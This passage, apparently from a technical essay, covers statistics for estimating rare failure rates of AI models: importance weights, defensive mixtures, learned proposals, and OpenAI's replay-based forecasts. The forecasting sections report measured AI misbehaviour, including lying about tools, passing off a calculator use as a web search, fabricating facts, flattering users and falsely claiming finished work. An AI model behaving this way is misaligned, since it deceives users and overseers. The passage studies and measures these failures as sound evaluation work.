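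Another experiment by Khan and colleagues shows how much data it can take to detect a wrong value of L. Using a yeast dataset with known outcomes, they checked whether a model fitted to the tested region was consistent with each value. L = 2 passed in 99.5% of repeats with 5,000 data points, but in only 10.6% with 10,000. The outcomes in that experiment were common, so each data point was far more informative than a test run that almost always succeeds.

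The estimated bound also converges more slowly with more features. Its squared error shrinks at best in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. With five features, halving the typical error takes about 128 times as many runs, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. Adding features also loosens the bounds, because most sessions end up far from one another.

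Both groups of researchers advise against settling on one value of L in advance. Khan and colleagues work out which values of L would support a given decision. In the Yahoo example, a manager who would adopt one of the sites only if its click rate was at least 4.5% could do so if L was no more than 0.5, and could then judge whether that was plausible. Ma and colleagues raise L until the conclusion fails, then compare that value with how sharply outcomes vary in the well-covered data. They use a high percentile of the observed slopes because noise can make the steepest slope misleadingly large. In their simulated example, the 95th percentile gave reliable intervals and the 80th didn't always, though the 80th was enough for the bonus experiment shown above.

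Ma and colleagues use the cautious bound only where overlap is poor and ordinary normal intervals elsewhere. They compute a 97.5% interval for each region, then add the lower ends and the upper ends to get a 95% interval for the whole dataset. When the region of poor overlap is small, this interval is much shorter than one from a cautious analysis of all the data. The assistant's developer can't use normal intervals in the tested contexts, because they already fail there, but a Fay–Feuer limit could take their place.

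A developer who has no sensible measure of distance might still be able to rank contexts by difficulty. Khan and colleagues show that the same framework can use an ordering, such as the assumption that outcomes get steadily worse as a medical risk score rises. If sessions with attached files are easier for the assistant than long sessions, their failure rate is at most 0.01, which again gives a deployment rate of at most 0.00113. Checking the ordering in the tests requires enough failures in each context to rank them, but the typical evaluation has no failures in long sessions and would therefore rank long sessions as the easiest context.

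### Predicting the missing rate with a model

Bounds are often too wide to settle a decision, so many analysts instead fit a statistical model to the tested data and use it to estimate a single failure rate for the unsupported traffic. Zivich and colleagues point out that the model has to be correct where there are no data, and a good fit to the tested data can't establish that.

In one of their simulated examples, an HIV trial admits only patients with a starting immune cell count of up to 300. The benefit of treatment rises in a straight line with the starting count up to 300, then stays flat until the count reaches 800. A straight line fitted to the trial would be right for every patient in it, but for a man with a starting count of 800, it would predict a gain of 230 cells when the true gain is 130.

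The assistant's developer has even less to extrapolate from. The trial at least includes a range of cell counts, but no test run has an attached file. A regression model with a term for attachments would have no data to estimate that term, and the usual penalty on large coefficients would set it to exactly zero. The model would then predict that a session with a file fails as often as the same session without one. The predicted rate is 0.0001 if the sessions otherwise look like short chats and 0.01 if they look like long sessions.

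Lu and Basu's second analysis also uses a model, and it shows how little data a prediction can rest on. They predicted the effect for people under 18 from patients aged 18 to 20, and the effect for pregnant women from women who weren't pregnant. The trial had only 16 patients aged 18 to 20, two of them on methadone. They estimated an effect of 38.7 points for the excluded groups and again multiplied it by a range of values of k. The weak prediction hardly affects their conclusion because the excluded groups make up only 2% of the population. The assistant's missing share is also 2%, but the developer is trying to measure a rate below 2%.

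A better model would at least be less certain about contexts far from the data. Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021) propose one for medical studies in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*. A Gaussian process starts with a prior distribution over an unknown curve and updates it with observations. Each observation has less influence on more distant points, so the uncertainty grows smoothly as patients become less like those in the data. The method also doesn't need a cutoff between covered and uncovered groups.

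Far from all observations, however, the model simply returns the prior. In a simplified case with one treated patient, Zhu and colleagues derive the variance of the estimated effect for an untreated patient at distance D:

variance = η² × [1 − (η² / (σ² + η²)) × exp(−(D / l)²)]

Here η² is the prior variance, σ² is the noise variance in the outcomes, and l sets how quickly an observation's influence fades. When D is large, the exponential is almost zero, so the variance is close to η², its value before the study.

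Suppose the developer's prior for the failure rate on attached files is centred on 0.001, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the rate exceeds the critical value of 0.0035 is then about 29%. With a standard deviation of a factor of three, it is about 13%. The test runs affect these figures only through what the developer inferred from other contexts when choosing the prior.

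Zhu and colleagues designed their method for gaps that arise by chance, where the missing patients are probably not very different from the others. They think trimming or reweighting may suit gaps built into the population. Their model could reasonably help with a 1,000-run evaluation that happens to contain no long sessions, if it includes sessions of intermediate length. But the model assumes a continuous outcome with normally distributed noise, so the developer would have to adapt it for runs that either succeed or fail, and rarely fail.

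### Bringing in outside data

Information from outside the evaluation can help estimate failure rates in traffic that the test runs don't cover. Zivich and colleagues fit a statistical model to the part of the population that the trial covers and fill in the rest from other sources, such as observational studies, research on similar drugs, animal experiments or a panel of experts. In their framework, plain extrapolation is the special case that assumes, with complete certainty, that the correction is zero where data are missing. They suggest that anyone who wants to extrapolate should at least put a distribution around that zero.

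For the assistant, the most useful source might be an earlier version that already handled attachments. Suppose its developer graded 4,000 of its attachment sessions and found 12 failures, a rate of 0.003, and that the new version's rate on such sessions is between half and twice that. The missing rate is then between 0.0015 and 0.006, and the deployment rate is between 0.00096 and 0.00105. This interval is less than 1/200 as wide as the worst-case interval, which has a width of 0.02, but it still includes the limit of 0.001.

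Zivich and colleagues would call this range ignorance error, since the developer has no basis for preferring one value within it to another. Sampling error widens the range to between 0.00095 and 0.00114, because twelve failures are compatible with an expected number between about 6 and 21. This excludes sampling error in the tested contexts. If the outside evidence supports a probability distribution for the missing quantity, Zivich and colleagues instead draw from that distribution thousands of times, each time also drawing new values for the statistical model and a new sample of the target population. The spread of the results then includes both kinds of uncertainty.

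The factor of two in this calculation rests on the assumption that the new version resembles the old one. The developer can partly check this assumption by comparing the two versions in the tested contexts. But even with ten failures from each version, the ratio of their failure rates is uncertain by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. In long sessions, a 10,000-run evaluation produces 0.1 failures on average.

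## Choosing test runs so that the weights stay small

Unstable weights and missing contexts both come from the test shares, which the developer sets before testing starts. Long tool-using sessions have a weight of 80 only because they make up one test run in a thousand. If they made up one in ten, their weight would be 0.8, and the developer would not need to cap it or widen an interval because of it. The comparisons below all use 10,000 runs, so the improvement comes from planning rather than more testing.

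### Mixing in deployment traffic

The simplest precaution is to draw a fixed fraction δ of the runs at random from deployment traffic and take the rest from the existing test mix. The test share of context c becomes

q′(c) = (1 − δ) × q(c) + δ × p(c)

The last term alone is δ × p(c), so q′ can't be smaller than that, and

weight = p(c) / q′(c) ≤ p(c) / [δ × p(c)] = 1/δ

If 10% of the runs come from traffic, no weight can exceed 10, however the other 90% are chosen. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) recommends it as good practice and traces its variance bound to Tim Hesterberg's 1988 work.

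| Runs drawn from traffic | Largest weight | Long sessions | Sessions with attached files | Standard deviation | Evaluations with no long-session failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0.0025 | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 18 | 2 | 0.0019 | 84% |
| 10% | 10 | 89 | 20 | 0.0009 | 41% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 247 | 60 | 0.0005 | 8% |
| 50% | 2 | 405 | 100 | 0.0004 | 2% |
| All | 1 | 800 | 200 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |

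As before, the standard deviations leave out sessions with attached files. The largest weight rises to 100 in the second row because those sessions now have a weight.

The bound limits the variance to about 1/δ times what it would be if every run came from traffic. With δ = 10%, this roughly guarantees the precision of the 1,000 traffic runs alone, a standard deviation of 0.00096. The actual standard deviation is 0.00086, so the other 9,000 runs add very little precision, because nearly all of them are short chats and coding runs, which were not the source of the uncertainty. In this example the developer would do best to draw every run from traffic. A mixture is worthwhile only if the existing test set finds failures faster than ordinary use does.

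The 20 sessions with attached files bring that context into the support but are too few to estimate its failure rate well. If 1% of such sessions fail, the chance of seeing any failure among 20 is only 18%. If all 20 succeed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 15%, which would lower the most that attached files could add to the deployment rate from 0.02 to 0.003.

The developer has to compute the weights from the combined shares q′, which give every long session a weight of 9, whichever source it came from. If the developer instead keeps the old weight of 80 for long sessions from the test set, gives traffic runs a weight of 1, and averages the two estimates in proportion to their numbers of runs, the standard deviation is 0.0024 and almost all of the benefit is lost.

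He and Owen also advise drawing a fixed number of runs from each source instead of choosing the source at random for every run. This can't raise the variance, though it hardly lowers it for rare failures. Fixing the number of runs in each context also guarantees that no context on the list is left without runs by chance.

A new product has no traffic to draw from. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out that the safeguard can be another broad distribution, such as one with heavier tails than the target. A developer might use traffic from an earlier product, but the cap on the weights is then higher. If only 0.5% of the earlier product's sessions had attached files, a 10% mixture would give them a weight of 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.005), or 40. The test setup must also be able to run the sessions it draws, for example by replaying logged conversations.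 Drawing sessions with files doesn't help if the setup can't open them.

### The best split across contexts

Suppose the developer can give each context any share of the runs. In the variance of the weighted estimate, only the sum of p² × r / q over the contexts depends on the test shares, so the best split is the one that makes this sum smallest. Moving a few runs from one context to another raises the first context's term and lowers the second's. The size of each change is proportional to p² × r / q² in that context. As long as this quantity differs between two contexts, moving runs towards the larger one helps. At the best split it is therefore the same everywhere, which means

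q(c) = p(c) × √r(c) / Σ p × √r

Survey statisticians have a closely related rule called Neyman allocation. For the three tested contexts it gives:

| Context | Traffic share p | √r | p × √r | Best test share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 26.8% | 1.87 |
| Coding help | 0.40 | 0.0141 | 0.0057 | 30.3% | 1.32 |
| Long tool-using sessions | 0.08 | 0.1000 | 0.0080 | 42.9% | 0.19 |

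Long sessions get about 43% of the runs, although they are 8% of traffic. The estimate's standard deviation falls to about 0.0002, a fifth of the true rate. To reach the same precision, the original test mix would need 185 times as many runs, and a mix that mirrors traffic would need 2.7 times as many. The developer can expect about 43 failures in long sessions, each adding only 0.00002 to the estimate, so one more or one fewer barely changes it.

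The weights-only effective sample size, which was too high before, is too low for this design. It is about 6,500, which implies that the weighted runs are less informative than the same number of real uses. For estimating the failure rate, they are as informative as about 27,000 real uses.

If long sessions cost more to run than chats, the developer should divide r by the cost of a run before taking the square root. A context whose runs cost 25 times as much then gets a fifth as many runs, relative to the others.

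The rule requires the failure rates in advance, but it uses their square roots, which reduces the effect of a wrong guess. If the developer guesses that long sessions fail once in 1,000 instead of once in 100, those sessions get 19% of the runs and the standard deviation rises only from 0.00019 to 0.00022. A guess ten times too high raises it by the same amount. But a guess of zero gives the context no runs, which puts it outside the support.

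| Design (10,000 runs) | Short chat | Coding help | Long sessions | Attached files | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test mix | 6,000 | 3,990 | 10 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 10% from traffic | 5,900 | 3,991 | 89 | 20 | 0.00086 |
| All from traffic | 5,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 200 | 0.00030 |
| Equal numbers | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.00022 |
| Best split, guessing that 1% of sessions with files fail | 2,421 | 2,738 | 3,873 | 968 | 0.00020 |
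| Best split, tested contexts only | 2,680 | 3,032 | 4,288 | 0 | 0.00019 |

Giving every context 2,500 runs is nearly as precise as the best split and doesn't require knowing any failure rates. It does this well partly because p × √r happens to be similar for the three tested contexts. The last row has the smallest standard deviation because it assigns no runs to sessions with attached files, which the column leaves out. The row above it is better for a developer who needs a rate for all traffic. If 968 sessions with files all succeeded, such sessions could add at most about 0.00006 to the deployment rate.

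The best split of test runs also depends on the kind of failure. For mistaken file deletions, which can occur only in long sessions, every run should be a long session. For a failure equally common in every context, the runs should follow the traffic shares. He and Owen compare a mixture of several test distributions with whichever of them turns out to be best. If J distributions get equal shares and a correction subtracts quantities whose averages are already known, the mixture's variance is at most J times what the best distribution would have given with the whole budget. They consider equal shares too cautious when there are many distributions and only a few are useful. With equal shares, a developer with 200 contexts would have 50 runs for each, and most would go to contexts that barely affect the estimate.

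### Finding the failure rates with a pilot

A developer with no idea of the failure rates can use part of the budget to estimate them. He and Owen describe this approach for mixtures, using a preliminary sample to choose what share of the main sample to draw from each distribution. They show that the variance is a convex function of these shares, so a numerical search can't get stuck at a split that is only locally best. This matters when the candidate distributions overlap and no simple formula gives the best split.

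Suppose the assistant's pilot consists of 500 runs in each of the four contexts, the test setup can now open files, and 1% of sessions with files fail. A typical pilot would have about five failures in long sessions, five in sessions with files, and none in short chats or coding help. Using these rates directly in the formula would assign all 8,000 remaining runs to long sessions and sessions with files, leaving none for short chats and coding help, which make up 90% of traffic.

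A smaller pilot can cause a more serious error. With 100 runs in each context, there is a 37% chance that no long session fails. The formula would then drop the context that produces most of the failures.

One remedy is to add one failure to each pilot count. The remaining 8,000 runs then split into 44% short chats, 35% coding runs, 17% long sessions and 4% sessions with files. Pooling the pilot with the main stage gives a standard deviation of 0.00023, compared with 0.00021 if the developer had known every rate in advance.

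Pooling also introduces a small bias. Contexts that happen to show few failures in the pilot get fewer runs in the main stage, so their low pilot rates are diluted less than rates that happen to be high. Here the pooled estimate is about 2% too low on average. Using only the main-stage runs avoids the bias but raises the standard deviation to 0.00028.

### Learning where a model fails

A pilot works for four contexts but not for prompts that vary in many ways at once. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used failures to guide the sampling. They varied the names and numbers in nine templates for school maths problems, which gave roughly 100,000 problems per template. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem between 4 and 24 times, and a wrong majority vote counted as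 a failure.

The failures clustered heavily on particular input values. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, and 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on it came from problems where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, one of 31 possible values. A single value also accounted for 86% of Qwen's failures on a template about sugar and water, and 81% of Gemini's on one about a fruit field.

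The researchers exploited this with the cross-entropy method, which learns a proposal in rounds. It starts by drawing every value with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, they ran the model on a batch of problems, kept the ones it failed, and made the values found in those problems more likely, counting each failure by its importance weight. Each round moved only a tenth of the way towards the new probabilities, so even a value that never appeared in a failure kept at least 35% of its original probability. The researchers then made 10%, 30% or 50% of the draws uniform, as a defensive mixture.

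Kim and colleagues measured the gain as the number of uniformly drawn runs needed for a given interval width, divided by the number needed with the learned proposal. The largest gain was 156, for Gemini on the fruit-field template with 16 votes. With the same template, model and mixture but only four votes, it was 1.06. Among the 17 pairs of model and template with results at the largest number of votes, the median gain was about 4.6 with a 10% mixture, and one pair had no gain. They report that gains were similar whatever the mixing fraction, which holds for most pairs, but the gain of 156 fell to 85 with a 30% mixture.

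The formula for the best split helps explain why strong clustering often brings only modest gains. Suppose an evaluator of the juggler template separates only the problems with 2/7 from all the others. The remaining 18% of failures are scattered over 97% of the problems, so finding them still takes many runs, and the best split needs only about three times fewer runs than uniform sampling. The learned proposal adjusts the other values too, and its gains on this template ranged from 2.4 to 5.4.

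The estimated failure rates also differed between models that score similarly on ordinary benchmarks. On one template with 16 votes, the estimate was 0.000254 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.000614 for Qwen, and the 99% intervals were far apart.

Two choices in the study make the method look better than a developer should expect. The researchers left out nine pairs of model and template because 100,000 problems produced no failure. Failures are rarest in these cases, so a learned proposal would help most there, but it has no failures to learn from. If a round finds no failure, the method leaves the probabilities unchanged, and if no round does, it amounts to uniform sampling. The lowest failure rate the researchers estimated was also 17 times higher than the "five nines" in the title implies (0.00017, compared with one failure in 100,000).

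The other choice was to count a gain from a setting only if at least 98 of its 100 intervals contained the true rate. Kim and colleagues computed each 99% interval from a separate sample set, and they knew the true rate from resampling a large stock of saved answers. The rule is sensible for a fair comparison, since a narrow interval that misses the true rate is no gain. But a developer running one evaluation can't tell whether their setting would have passed. The rule also isn't strict, because a setting whose intervals contained the true rate only 95% of the time would pass about one time in eight.

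As in the ARC experiments, the researchers had defined the target distribution themselves, so every weight was exact.

### Choosing how far to alter a model

Angell and colleagues faced a similar choice when they sampled answers from a model altered to fail more often. They report matching direct estimates across their harmful requests with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but it also moves the model further from the original, which makes the weights more variable.

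They chose the strength with a version of the cross-entropy method. They sampled answers to a tenth of the requests under many settings, picked the setting that gave the highest weighted probability to the failures they had found, and used it for every request. In a test with 500 samples per request, this setting had the lowest error on all five models of the settings they tried. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts in response to 20 ordinary but leading questions for each trait. The advantage over direct sampling was larger for the rarer failures.

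Unlike the mixture at the start of this section, the altered model in Angell and colleagues' method mixes in the original model's probabilities at each token. This guarantees support but doesn't keep the weights small. If the original has a share α, the weight can grow by a factor of up to 1/α at every token, so an answer with 50 mixed tokens and a 10% share could in principle have a weight of 10⁵⁰. With the same share, choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, and weighting by the combined probability, would cap the weight at 10. Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by switching to the original model after a set number of tokens, since later tokens don't affect the weight.

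The method needs the parameters of the model under test, so outside evaluators usually can't apply it to commercial systems. It also depends on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and reweighting doesn't correct that judge's mistakes.

### A daily measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used the same idea in production for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Every day the system draws a sample of the items that people viewed, and a language model labels each one. In the main design, an item's chance of selection is proportional to

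number of views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's moderation models, and ε is a small positive constant. The estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. The scores are therefore used to choose which items get labelled, but not as labels. If a score is missing, as it often is for new items, the system uses that day's median score.

Compared with sampling by views alone, this design made violating items 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as common in the samples for three policy areas. The system labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each area and can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% of the average rate. By the paper's formula, detecting changes that small takes the equivalent of roughly 500 to 900 equally weighted violating items a day. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check the estimates.

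Adding the constant ε is equivalent to using a defensive mixture. Selecting items in proportion to views × (score + ε) is the same as drawing a fraction of the sample by views alone and the rest by views × score. The fraction drawn by views alone is ε divided by the sum of ε and the average score. In the paper's simulation, the average score is about 0.2 and ε is one in a million, so this defensive fraction is about 0.0005%. Every item has some chance of selection, but a violating item with a score near zero could have a weight of about 200,000. An ε of about 0.023 would cap the weights at 10. The value Pinterest uses in production isn't public.

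Dobi and colleagues warn that a few heavily weighted items can sway the daily estimate when the true rate is very low. Their dashboards show an effective sample size computed only from the weights, so staff can't use it to tell whether those items are violating. They also keep every sampled item so that staff can look up what caused a jump. When they replace the risk-scoring model, they compute the estimate with both the old and new scores and check that the results agree within sampling error. An AI developer could run the same check with two proposal distributions.

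In many policy areas, sampling error isn't the main reason the figure moves from day to day. Dobi and colleagues attribute more of the movement to inconsistent labels and shifts in topic. Labelling errors are especially damaging for rare failures. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 0.00093, and the model that grades its runs catches 90% of failures but also flags one good run in 1,000. The measured rate would be about 0.0018, nearly twice the truth. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for correcting this:

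corrected rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

They prefer to monitor the two error rates in production rather than apply the correction. For the assistant, the correction would be unreliable unless the developer knew the false-positive rate of 0.001 to within a small fraction of its value.

### Kinds of failure that the sampler never learned

A learned proposal mostly produces failures like those it was trained on. If the system also fails in another way, the proposal may almost never produce that failure, and the estimate will be too low without looking unstable. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved this for a simple case in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, which studies how to test self-driving cars in simulation.

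Arief and colleagues consider a system that receives one random input from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero. The system fails if the input is at least γ or at most −kγ. The evaluator knows only about failures on the high side and samples from a bell curve centred on γ. Arief and colleagues show that with any realistic number of runs, the estimate settles on the probability of a high-side failure alone. The measured relative error stays modest, while the true relative error grows exponentially with γ.

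With γ = 4 and k = 0.8, for example, the high side has probability 0.000032 and the low side, below −3.2, has probability 0.00069, so the true failure rate is 0.00072. In 10,000 runs, the evaluator would see about 5,000 failures and report a rate of 0.000032, give or take 4%, which is 23 times too low. A million more runs wouldn't expose the mistake, because the chance that a single run lands on the low side is about three in ten trillion.

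The same thing happened with a real language model when Reichherzer and colleagues sampled failures of the wrong form. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), the longer account of the ARC work on rare outputs, attributes the limitation to importance sampling's need to find inputs that cause the failure. If those are hard to find, the estimate will probably be zero. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no examples of the failure, which fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare output. This method beat plain sampling but was generally less accurate than importance sampling on their small models.

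A defensive mixture offers some protection. If 10% of the 10,000 runs in the bell-curve example come from the original distribution, those 1,000 runs will contain 0.69 low-side failures on average, so about half of all evaluations would include at least one. Each such failure would alert the evaluator to low-side failures, but it would also add about 0.001 to the estimate, more than the whole true rate. Evaluations with no low-side failures would still report about 0.00003.

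Only the ordinary runs provide evidence about failures that the learned part never produces. By the rule of three, if 1,000 ordinary runs show no new kind of failure, such failures could still occur up to 0.3% of the time. That is three times the assistant's entire failure rate, and a narrow interval from the learned part doesn't change it. To rule out an unknown kind of failure at a rate of one in 2,000, the developer would need about 6,000 ordinary runs without seeing one. A learned proposal can reduce the number of runs needed to measure known failures, but not the number of ordinary runs needed to rule out unknown ones.

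The mixture reduces precision, though usually not by much. Even if the proposal were perfect for the known failures, adding a fraction δ of ordinary runs would give the estimate a relative variance of δ / (1 − δ), divided by the number of runs. With 10,000 runs, 10% of them ordinary, the relative error is about 0.3%. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) includes the same term in its bound for learned proposals, along with another that grows with the learning error and shrinks as δ rises. A developer who doubts the proposal should therefore choose a larger δ.

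Arief and colleagues suggest estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They use a first batch of runs to train a classifier that marks out a region meant to contain every failure, along with some inputs that don't fail. They then estimate the probability of that whole region with a proposal that covers each of its parts. A poor classifier makes the region too large, so the bound is too high but still valid.

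The guarantee that no failure lies outside the region depends on the assumption that if one input fails, every input at least as extreme in all respects fails too. This may be reasonable for a car braking for an obstacle, where a shorter distance and a higher speed are both worse. It is much harder to defend for an assistant. Longer sessions may be riskier on the whole, but a session of 50 steps can succeed where one of 20 steps failed, and the wordings of a request have no obvious order.

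## Replaying past traffic: OpenAI's test of forecast failure rates

Test runs drawn from a model's deployment traffic need no weights, but a new model has no traffic before its release. The closest substitute is traffic from the model it will replace. Williams and colleagues tested how well this works by using conversations with older OpenAI models to forecast how often newer ones would misbehave, then comparing the forecasts with the rates after release.

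OpenAI sampled users' messages uniformly from the old traffic and did not reweight them, so every sampled conversation counted once. The results show how much error a change in traffic causes when nobody corrects for it, but not how much of that error importance weights would remove.

### How the replay works

For each sampled message, the researchers kept only the conversation up to that point and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of flagged replies was the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's replies to real users. In the terms of the invented example, the test shares q come from the old model's traffic and p comes from the new model's traffic.

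The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 the researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were deception, such as lying about tools. All 20 were rare, with realised rates between 2 and 322 per 100,000 replies.

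The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They analysed the April forecasts rather than the March ones.

### Forecasts that held up

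Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

The researchers also checked whether the simulation predicted which way a rate would move. They compared the simulated rates of the new and old models, which cancels any bias that affects both equally. In the 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times. OpenAI's usual test set, made up of past conversations that had made earlier models misbehave, got it right 7 times. Three of its six misses were ties on extremism, where it found no failures in either model.

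The 92% success rate comes from only 13 cases, spread across nine categories and three releases, and four of them concern GPT-5.4. Even if the cases were independent, 12 out of 13 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 64%. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% without the number of cases. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right eight times and the usual test set nine times.

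Before release, a developer also doesn't know how much the real rate will change, but it can select cases by how much the simulated rate changed. Based on the paper's rounded rates, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in ten of them.

### Forecasts that missed

The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast failure rates better than assuming each rate stayed the same as the previous model's. The data didn't support it (p = 0.66). The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

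| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of the forecast | Error of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Confirmation hacking (needless questions to the user) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
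| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the result as a web search. The forecast was 21 times too low. It implied that the rate would fall from 11.0, but the rate rose to 35.2. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because 200,000 replayed conversations would have contained about 70 cases at the actual rate, compared with about three at the forecast rate.

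The simulation did better than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories. But the hypothesis test used an average score that measures how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were correct. Common failures dominate this score. It penalises the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were nine times as common. Excluding a single category can also change the result. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, and a much worse average if lying about tools were excluded.

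The p-value was 0.64 for the first forecasts and 0.20 for the revised ones. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this made the old rate a stronger baseline and raised the p-value to its final 0.66. They also corrected the forecasts based on OpenAI's usual test set. The simulation still beat these in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers caution against treating that result as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the data.

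The simulation predicted more accurately than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. This difference is partly due to how the categories were grouped, since the old rate is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and always by less in the second.

Using the same graders before and after release can also make the forecasts look better than they are. Suppose the graders wrongly flag ten good replies in every 100,000. True rates of 2 and 8 per 100,000 would then appear as 12 and 18, and a fourfold error would look like a 1.5-fold error.

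### Separating the traffic from the test environment

A forecast can miss because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. The ratio of the forecast to the realised rate then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (simulated on old traffic / simulated on new traffic) × (simulated on new traffic / real rate)

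The first factor changes only the conversations, keeping the model and the environment fixed. The second replaces the simulation with the real product, using the same conversations. The two factors can have opposite effects and partly cancel.

Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The change in traffic can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. They suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling system and the one that serves real users, which they have since fixed. Replaying tool use is also hard because a tool's response depends on files and web pages that have since changed.

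A modest shift in use could plausibly make a forecast from old traffic 2.5 times too low for the invented assistant. If the share of long tool-using sessions rose from 8% to 22% and the other contexts shrank in proportion, the failure rate over the tested contexts would rise from 0.00093 to about 0.0023.

The figure of 2.5 is the largest error among 20 categories for a single release. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same chat product, so their users probably behaved similarly. Some of that error may be noise, because the rarest categories had only a few failures in each simulation. The first factor compares two simulations, so it can't measure how much the change in traffic affected calculator hacking if the simulated browser rarely triggers that failure.

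Traffic also changes while a model is in use. In the earlier releases, the typical category varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so not all of this variation comes from users. Williams and colleagues sampled from long windows and concluded that sampling from the most recent weeks might have worked better.

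The environment seems to have improved since. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from the conversations caused false positives for fabricated facts. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that replaying GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5 gave a median error of 1.2 times, with larger errors mostly in rare categories and mostly consistent with noise. This test measures only the second factor. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real rates because it had since changed the simulation too much.

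### Older public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay private traffic, so the researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. The researchers sampled 100,000 conversations at random and had each new model rewrite the last reply.

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. Both sets of forecasts used simulated replies, so the conversations themselves probably account for most of the gap. Using traffic that was two to three years out of date increased the average error by about 40%, less than one might expect. But WildChat was much worse for choosing between models, identifying which of two would misbehave more only 63.9% of the time, against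 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and looked at where WildChat fails. For 95% of their forecasts, the error was at most a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that they associate with longer tasks and tool use, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a job. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all misalignment categories, unless a few very large errors account for most of the 37-fold difference.

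They attribute the weakness to contexts largely missing from WildChat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello. The simulated tools may also contribute, since these categories depend on them most. Some failures can appear without a long session, because replaying WildChat produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

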